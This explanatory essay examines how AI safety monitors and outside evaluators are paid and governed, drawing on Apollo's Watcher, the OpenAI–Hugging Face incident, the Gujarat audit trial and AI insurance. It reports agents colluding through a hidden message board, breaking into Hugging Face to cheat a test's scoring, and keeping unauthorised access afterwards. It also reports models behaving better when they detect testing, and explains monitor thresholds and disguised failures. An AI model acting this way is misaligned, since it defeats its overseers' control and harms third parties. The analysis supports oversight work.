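Reading unflagged actions at random would hardly help. If one action in ten million is a serious failure, someone who read 50 a day would need about 550 years to find one. A better method is to plant failures that can do no damage and count how many the monitor catches. With 100 planted plain failures, one threshold would catch about 82 and the other about 54, a difference too large to be chance. The seller could also run a slower, more expensive monitor overnight on the 950 or so actions that score between the two thresholds.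 Somebody outside the sales team should choose the planted failures and include plenty of disguised ones.

Apollo's real product gives customers a similar choice. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes Watcher, a monitor that rates each action from 1 to 10 by how much control the user has already lost or would lose if it went ahead. Customers choose the score at which Watcher blocks an action. Apollo says their security teams can also let individual engineers adjust the monitor's sensitivity within set limits. Apollo has a commercial reason to be flexible. Its *Watcher is now self-serve* cites a survey by the security company Snyk in which 80% of developers said they bypassed their employer's rules on AI code security, and concludes that people get around security that slows them down.

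Apollo advises never blocking an action rated 1 to 3, such as running a test, and always blocking one rated 9 or 10, such as destroying live data that nobody can recover. With these settings, Watcher would probably have stopped the agent that wiped PocketOS's database. It might well have allowed the step before, because Apollo gives a 5 to an agent that reads a file of credentials unnecessarily, and the default setting blocks only actions rated 6 or higher.

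The customer controls the range in between, and early signs of scheming could easily fall there. For example, Apollo gives an 8 to an agent that creates a helper with broad permissions and no monitoring. A customer tired of interruptions might prefer not to be alerted to such behavior.

### What PBC law requires

Customers can't check most of this, so much depends on whether Apollo's managers keep doing work that nobody pays them for. The company's legal form is meant to help with that.

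Apollo's announcement didn't say which state it incorporated in, but Delaware's law is the usual model. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires a PBC's directors to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's founding document. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board that usually put profit first could still say that it had balanced all three. Courts generally accept a board's decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, and if a sensible person could approve it.

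Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company worth $1 billion, that means $20 million of shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. Customers can't sue to enforce the duty, and neither can members of the public harmed when a safety product fails.

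These rules support Manifund's view that the law protects directors who put the mission first but barely requires them to. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post asked why anyone would bother forming a PBC, since ordinary companies often do things that cost them money and their chief executives explain that it will pay off in the long run. The commenter mentioned the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and thought PBCs were slightly less attractive to investors. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety start-up, replied that no investor had seemed to care at the seed stage.

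Ben & Jerry's is a mixed example. It sold itself to Unilever in 2000, and its co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in 2025, complaining that the brand had lost its independence. A company's legal form can matter when it is sold. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control for cash, they generally have to seek the best price, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation may accept a lower offer from a buyer they trust with the mission. Larger firms have bought many AI security start-ups, so Apollo's directors could well face that choice.

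### Apollo's own safeguards

Apollo added several protections that the law does not require. It reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He seems unlikely to keep quiet to protect a sale, since he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024.

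The board had three members at the time of the announcement, one of them a mission director. When it grows to six, two will be mission directors, so they can decide a question only when the other directors disagree. They can still see how the company spends its money, ask awkward questions and resign in public, and a public resignation would hurt a company whose business depends on trust. The announcement did not specify who can remove a mission director, which may matter more than the number of seats.

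A mission director could sensibly ask for the results of planted-failure tests before every board meeting. Unlike a revenue report, those results would show whether the monitor was raising fewer alerts because it had improved or because it was missing more failures.

Apollo also put product development in a separate team, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of incentives implies it should. But it can't keep the teams entirely apart, because its case for selling products is that each team learns from the other. By May 2026 the monitoring team had a research group and a product group that "feed into each other". The research group works on new monitors, the product group brings them to customers, and the company publishes findings that frontier developers can use. Apollo's researchers may therefore learn things from customers that Conjecture's could not have learned from a transcription service.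 The arrangement also exposes half of the monitoring team to customers' wishes, while the scientists who study scheming are further removed from them.

Apollo said it had chosen investors who understood and supported its mission. Fifty Years, which had also backed Elicit, led the first round, and Ralston's Safe AI Fund took part. The choice of investors matters more than usual at a PBC, because its shareholders are both the people most likely to press for profit and the only people who can sue if the board neglects its public purpose. Apollo had already decided, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), not to take investment from companies whose models it evaluates. If Apollo later needs $100 million for computing, it will have to raise money from much larger funds and may have less choice of investors than it did in the first round.

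Philanthropists still fund part of Apollo's governance work and some of its research, which fits Hobbhahn's view that governance makes a poor product. This funding also lets the company keep its policy staff through a bad year for sales, provided the donors don't conclude that a company with investors no longer needs their money.

Apollo has so far been willing to annoy an important client. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it sent six people to work inside OpenAI for four months in November 2026, after securing the right to describe publicly the limits OpenAI placed on them. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo was using that right and considered the access too narrow for a credible assessment.

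### OpenAI and Anthropic as precedents

Two much larger public benefit corporations (PBCs) have already had to choose between safety and growth. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a PBC and removed the limits on what investors could earn. Its non-profit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and dismiss the new company's directors. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had influence over the change, that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The strongest protections therefore came from outside ordinary PBC law, which would have let the directors weigh profits in those decisions too.

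They did not prevent the security breaches that OpenAI's agents caused in the summer of 2026. In August, however, Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the company had since taken the expensive step of pausing its largest reinforcement-learning run while it studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". Heath found it hard to imagine a listed company doing this without a strong reaction from the stock market.

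Anthropic has been a PBC since it was founded in 2021. In earlier versions of its main safety policy, it promised to stop developing or releasing more powerful models if they approached dangerous abilities before adequate safeguards were ready. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing, according to PC Gamer, that pausing alone was pointless while everyone else raced ahead. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any developer's safety promises. PBC law gave these outsiders no way to object. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that its signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners, and the organisers cited the February decision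 among their reasons.

In August, Anthropic had answered similar doubts by saying that its commitment to scaling safely was unchanged and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had made OpenAI pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it paused some of its own training because Claude had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning. In December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had postponed its next large pretraining run until at least January 2027.

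Anthropic paused after it had stopped promising to. A generous reading is that its leaders take safety seriously with or without a written rule. A less generous one is that it acted only when something had visibly gone wrong, and under pressure from its own industry. Fortune (2026) noted that some people credited the pause to an open letter. Its signatories, more than 1,100 employees of four frontier developers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help create a way of slowing AI development if that became necessary. In both readings, the people in charge and the events of the summer explain the decision better than the company's legal form does.

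Apollo doesn't train frontier models, so it is under much less pressure to race. But it also can't rely on the kind of alarm that made the two developers act. News spreads within days when an agent breaks into another company, while there would be no news if a monitor slowly became worse at catching disguised failures.

### What Watcher had shown by late 2026

Apollo introduced Watcher in February 2026 with Tailscale, a company that makes secure networking software. Watcher checked for more than 20 kinds of failure at launch, and over 40 by the time Apollo offered a free version.

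Watcher Live, the part of Watcher that blocks agents' actions as they happen, checks them in stages to save money. On Apollo's own traffic, fixed rules approve or reject about 55% of actions immediately. A fast, cheap AI model checks the rest and passes doubtful ones, about 6% of all actions, to a more capable and expensive model for a final decision. If a company's agents took a million actions a day, the expensive model would check about 60,000 of them, and Watcher would block fewer than 1,000.

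To measure what Watcher misses, Apollo plants failures in recordings of real coding sessions. Its main test set has 1,965 actions. Watcher flagged 92.9% of the most serious failures (those rated 8 to 10), including all of those rated 9 or 10, and blocked none of the harmless actions. These are good results, but Apollo chose the models and thresholds that did best on its own tests, so the figures probably overstate Watcher's performance a little. Other AI models supplied most of the severity ratings, after Apollo compared their ratings with more than 100 by a human researcher.

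The test is also too small to settle how often the monitor raises false alarms, the question customers care about most. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.15% would have about a one-in-20 chance of getting through 2,000 harmless actions without a false alarm. At a company with a million actions a day, the same monitor would raise about 1,500 false alarms daily. To show with similar confidence that the rate was below 0.005%, Apollo would need about 60,000 harmless actions in a row with no false alarm, which a customer of that size produces in about an hour and a half.

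This is an advantage of having customers, and it fits Hobbhahn's argument about data. But while customers complain about false alarms as soon as they happen, they can tell Apollo almost nothing about disguised failures they didn't notice. For those, Apollo still has to rely on its own planted examples.

Some of what Apollo has learned should be useful beyond its product. It found that failures planted in real coding sessions were more varied than those in the simplified environments researchers normally use, because real work gives an attacker more places to hide an attack. It therefore suspects that the usual tests underestimate how often attacks would succeed. The sessions came from Apollo's own staff and a collection called SWE-chat, so this finding came from studying real work but may not have required paying customers. Apollo has also tested the monitoring systems that Anthropic and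 OpenAI build into their coding agents, which gives its findings a more direct route to frontier developers than sales to other businesses would.

By December 2026, Apollo Research said that Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens a month for fast-growing companies that build agents and for multinational businesses. Apollo gave no revenue figure, and some users pay nothing because Watcher has a free version. In January, Hobbhahn had called monitoring the most obvious candidate for an AGI safety product, but added that nobody had yet verified this in practice. Watcher's heavy use suggests that he was right about demand, but it is still unclear whether the work transfers to AGI safety.

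Multinational businesses also appear in his third example of a company being pulled sideways. Apollo has a better reason to serve them than that company does, because these businesses use some of the same coding agents that frontier developers use on their own research. Apollo also hasn't obviously neglected its original work. In December it was still publishing research on how training makes bad traits more common in models, which has no evident appeal to Watcher's customers.

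Those customers may have helped most by insisting that monitoring be cheap. Apollo estimates that Watcher adds 3 to 5% to the cost of running an agent. Heath reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring in August added roughly 20% to the computing it covered. The two systems do different jobs, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a developer deciding how many of its own agents to monitor would find a 5% increase much easier to justify than a 20% one.

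## Evaluators paid by the companies they test, and other ways to pay them

A business that buys a monitor for its agents usually wants it to find problems. A frontier developer that hires an outside evaluator has mixed feelings about finding problems, because they will be in its own models. A bad result could delay a release or frighten customers, and the developer decides whether the evaluator gets more work.

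### What a developer controls

An evaluator can report only on what the developer lets it see. It might truthfully report finding no deception in the version it tested while the developer's staff were using a more capable version that no outsider had examined. Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since details of how they train a model are valuable to competitors and thieves.

The length of an evaluator's access also affects what it can find. Some outside reviewers have had no access before a release, some less than a week and some more than 20 working days. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 test runs, and an evaluator can complete 400 runs a day. The evaluator has about an 18% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in five days, and about a 55% chance in 20 days. A developer that gives evaluators less time is therefore more likely to get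 a clean report, even when the evaluator is honest.

The developer may also have a say in what the evaluator publishes. If the developer removes a confidential transcript, the report can end up describing a shocking example only as the model having "sometimes took unwanted actions". This description is true, but it will worry fewer readers than the transcript would have.

The prospect of another contract also gives an evaluator a reason to choose the milder word when it can't decide whether a flaw is serious or moderate. Even if every evaluator ignores this incentive, developers can keep hiring the ones whose sincere opinions are mildest. Credit-rating agencies offer some evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors.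 Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To investigate, OpenAI brought in two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

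OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing the problem. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed to the problem. The investigation found that it had, which is useful to know but also one of the more comfortable findings for OpenAI. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

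Within those limits, the investigators got a lot of access. They originally planned two days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions. When their drafts pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with six days, about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. This suggests that evaluators have some bargaining power when they can report what they were not shown.

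Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind most of the other 5% of the agents, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

Under its standard policy, METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. But the investigators wrote in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and said this had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because an evaluator still needs the developer's permission to do its work.

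One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested laws requiring it after sufficiently severe incidents. Under such laws, a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by declining to invite the investigators again.

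### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company before the public uses it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

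The Hugging Face attack supports the first reason especially well. OpenAI told the investigators that the main model involved was never intended for release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. Hobbhahn had made a similar point in July in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside the developer, with access equivalent to an employee's. The developer would make specific claims about safety, and the evaluators would publicly try to verify or disprove them. Apollo warned that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo had become a company in January and had a commercial interest in the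 idea, but the July attack supports the proposal regardless of Apollo's reputation.

A list of claims shows readers what evaluators could not verify, which a general report might omit. In the pilot that began with OpenAI in November, for example, one claim is that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions. If OpenAI withholds the training data needed to check this, the list will still show the claim as unverified.

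Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms for another of the four organisations in the pilot. Transluce and METR are non-profits, while Apollo is a commercial evaluator. The table compares the three organisations' positions, using METR's August investigation.

| | Money | What OpenAI could restrict | What the evaluator could disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
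| METR | No payment; accepted free use of models | Any non-public information | The scope and terms in outline, and whether important redactions remained unexplained |
| Transluce | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |
| Apollo Research | Runs as a business, but refuses investment from developers it evaluates | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | The conditions and limits of its work, including the effect of redactions |

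Apollo's rule on investment prevents developers from owning part of the organization, but it does not remove the incentive that comes from selling them services. METR and Transluce avoid that incentive by taking no payment for these assessments. They then need other funding to pay their staff, and the developer still controls access.

The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish its results on internal-only models, though it can examine at least one. If it found one behaving like the model that led the July attack, the public would not learn of it from the report. Transluce will, however, send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there. OpenAI approves which Transluce employees take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

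Apollo has a different restriction, according to Mowshowitz. It can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. METR's next assessment looks more independent than its August one because METR would set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, subject to the agreed access.

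Working closely with a company can also bias an evaluator. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training meant to prevent scheming. Its researchers know where to look for problems, but they may also have become attached to the methods they are now judging. Duflo and colleagues mention psychologists' claim that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

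Apollo Research has argued that outside evaluators can gather the scarce expertise needed to detect scheming and use it at several developers. This works only if such assessments become normal. Having several clients would also make an evaluator more independent, because it would rely less on any one of them for income.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the inspected company no longer chooses or pays its inspector. Since 1996, the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Factories hired their own auditors, who needed new certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some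 auditors never took them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
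- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these invented readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than an implausibly clean result. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

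Average pollution at the factories then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They also had the most to fear from an accurate audit, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

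Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at factories under the new system. The state could therefore get much better audits without finding more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also thought the changes depended on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor might take the higher pay and still invent them. And as long as factories chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with some checks.

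### Who will choose the new auditors?

The six companies that signed the White House accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post reported that they promised to "hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. This wording suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

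The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, a month after they hire the auditors, so an auditor could start work before it has a settled standard to audit against. By the same date, each company will "aim" for an independent committee of its board to meet and review its compliance. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has already presented its embedded pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. A company's existing assessors might therefore count as its auditors.

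Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be hard to copy for AI. The trial could draw on 42 auditing firms in its first year, all qualified to take the same measurements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the supply of outside assessors for frontier models as "relatively nascent". OpenAI's four assessors do different jobs, so a lottery might assign Goodfire's interpretability researchers to inspect incident reports. Developers would also object to giving a randomly chosen firm access, since it would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

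A central pool looks much easier because it could work with only a few evaluators. If the six companies each contributed $10 million a year, an independent body would have $60 million to spend. It could match evaluators to the work and reappoint those who did it well, whatever the developers thought of their conclusions. A developer could still object to an evaluator on security grounds, but it would have to explain its reasons to someone outside the company.

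Evaluators would soon have uses for the money. An evaluator named Canal told Axios in July that a responsible test of whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Buying information about twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began. One frontier developer suggested letting its model look for flaws on the open internet instead, which would save the evaluator money but put other people at considerably more risk.

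Checking the auditors is harder for AI than for pollution. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar readings, but two competent AI evaluators may honestly disagree because they tried different prompts or define deception differently. Paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator might just encourage everyone to run the same conventional tests.

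Planting faults could avoid some of these problems. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. In an AI version, the person paying might train a harmless flaw into a test model, then send the model to several evaluators. This would show which evaluators could find that flaw and were willing to report it, though a flaw that arises by itself could be harder to find.

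Gujarat's factories could also mislead an honest auditor, because they knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. A model that recognises a test can similarly behave better during it, without its developer's help, and paying the evaluator differently won't prevent this. Searching records of the model's ordinary work, as embedded evaluators can, should help more.

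The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could respond to a bad report by closing a factory or having its electricity and water cut off, while the AI accord is voluntary. The researchers think factories cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive better information. Honest auditors would still tell boards, customers and governments things they need to know, but changing how auditors are paid probably wouldn't produce an improvement like Gujarat's.

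Governments can also run evaluations themselves, which makes most sense when a test involves classified information about weapons. Their testers don't depend on winning contracts from developers, but most of the expertise and data they need is in private companies. They have to ask the companies for access unless the law gives them a right to it.

### The argument that evaluations do harm

Some critics think better contracts would not address the main problem. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes evaluators as subordinates of the developers because they depend on developers for access. It argues that when a company's products might cause human extinction, evaluators should try to stop the company, or at least hold it to clear standards with penalties, rather than hope, as they do now, that developers will find their work useful.

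In the discussion around that argument, one writer also doubted the value of telling people unfamiliar with AI that a particular model can't cause a particular catastrophe yet, because they may miss the "yet" and hear that AI is safe. According to another contribution, people like evaluations because they seem cooperative. But cooperation gets harder when a result calls for something developers don't want to do.

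Critics also worry about personal ties. The field is small, and people move between evaluators, funders and developers, or share houses with people who work at them. A defender replied that it is fairer to judge organisations by what they do than by whom their staff know. One critic answered that much of what organisations do is hidden, so outsiders must rely on weaker evidence. Both have a point, and publishing the terms of each evaluation gives outsiders better evidence than personal ties do.

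The claim about dependence is well supported, including by METR's own footnote. The claim that evaluations do more harm than good is harder to support, because it depends on what would happen without them. Assessors friendly to developers could do great harm if they are the reason a government doesn't pass a law. But without the August investigation, the public would know much less about how hundreds of agents organised an attack, and people who want a law would have less evidence to show legislators.

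Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was voluntarily admitting credible assessors for its pilot, but he insisted that their access fell short of what Sam Altman had pledged. That seems a sensible way to treat a voluntary programme, provided somebody keeps pointing out such shortfalls.

The history of Gujarat's audits partly supports both sides. Before the trial, the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it barely used them, as the critics would predict. The remedy that worked changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, and the factories could not veto it.

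### Insurance as another payer

An insurer has a financial reason to want an honest evaluation, because it pays when a system it thought was safe causes a loss. The AI Underwriting Company, one of Hobbhahn's examples of a safety business, tries to use this incentive. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, lists the safeguards a business should have. An audit tests the business's agent against the standard, and the result helps determine whether the business can insure the agent and on what terms.

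The standard, the audit and the insurance make each other more useful. Auditors have specific requirements to test, insurers learn from the audit what they are covering, and claims show which safeguards the standard should have included. A customer that passes also gets insurance as well as a certificate.

Suppose an insurer believes an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, so the insurer might charge $130,000. If a lenient auditor missed a flaw and the true chance is 6%, the expected cost is $300,000, and the insurer loses $170,000 a year on average. After enough claims, the insurer should want a tougher auditor, while a developer that hires a lenient auditor may never have a comparable reason to complain.

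A company that both promotes the standard and sells the insurance still has a conflict of interest. It earns premiums as soon as customers meet the standard, while the losses may come years later, and a demanding standard could drive customers away. The arrangement works best if the insurer keeps a large share of the risk and losses are frequent enough for it to learn from them, as with a customer-service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't. Losses from scheming by a frontier model would be too infrequent, and an insurer might see no claims for years and then face one far larger than all its premiums.

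Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times. If 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, and their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will get more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and their accidents all come from one flaw in it, the insurer could face no claims for 99 years and $1 billion of claims in the hundredth. The average yearly cost is $10 million in both cases, but only an insurer with a great deal of spare capital could survive the billion-dollar year.

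The roughly $20 billion of cover that Trout thought a single company could buy would pay for only a tiny part of the losses from an AI-assisted pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. An insurer with a $50 million limit on its policy would lose the same $50 million whether an accident did $100 million of damage or $16 trillion. It would therefore have good reason to pay for tests that prevent ordinary accidents, but very little reason to pay extra for tests that look only for catastrophic risks.
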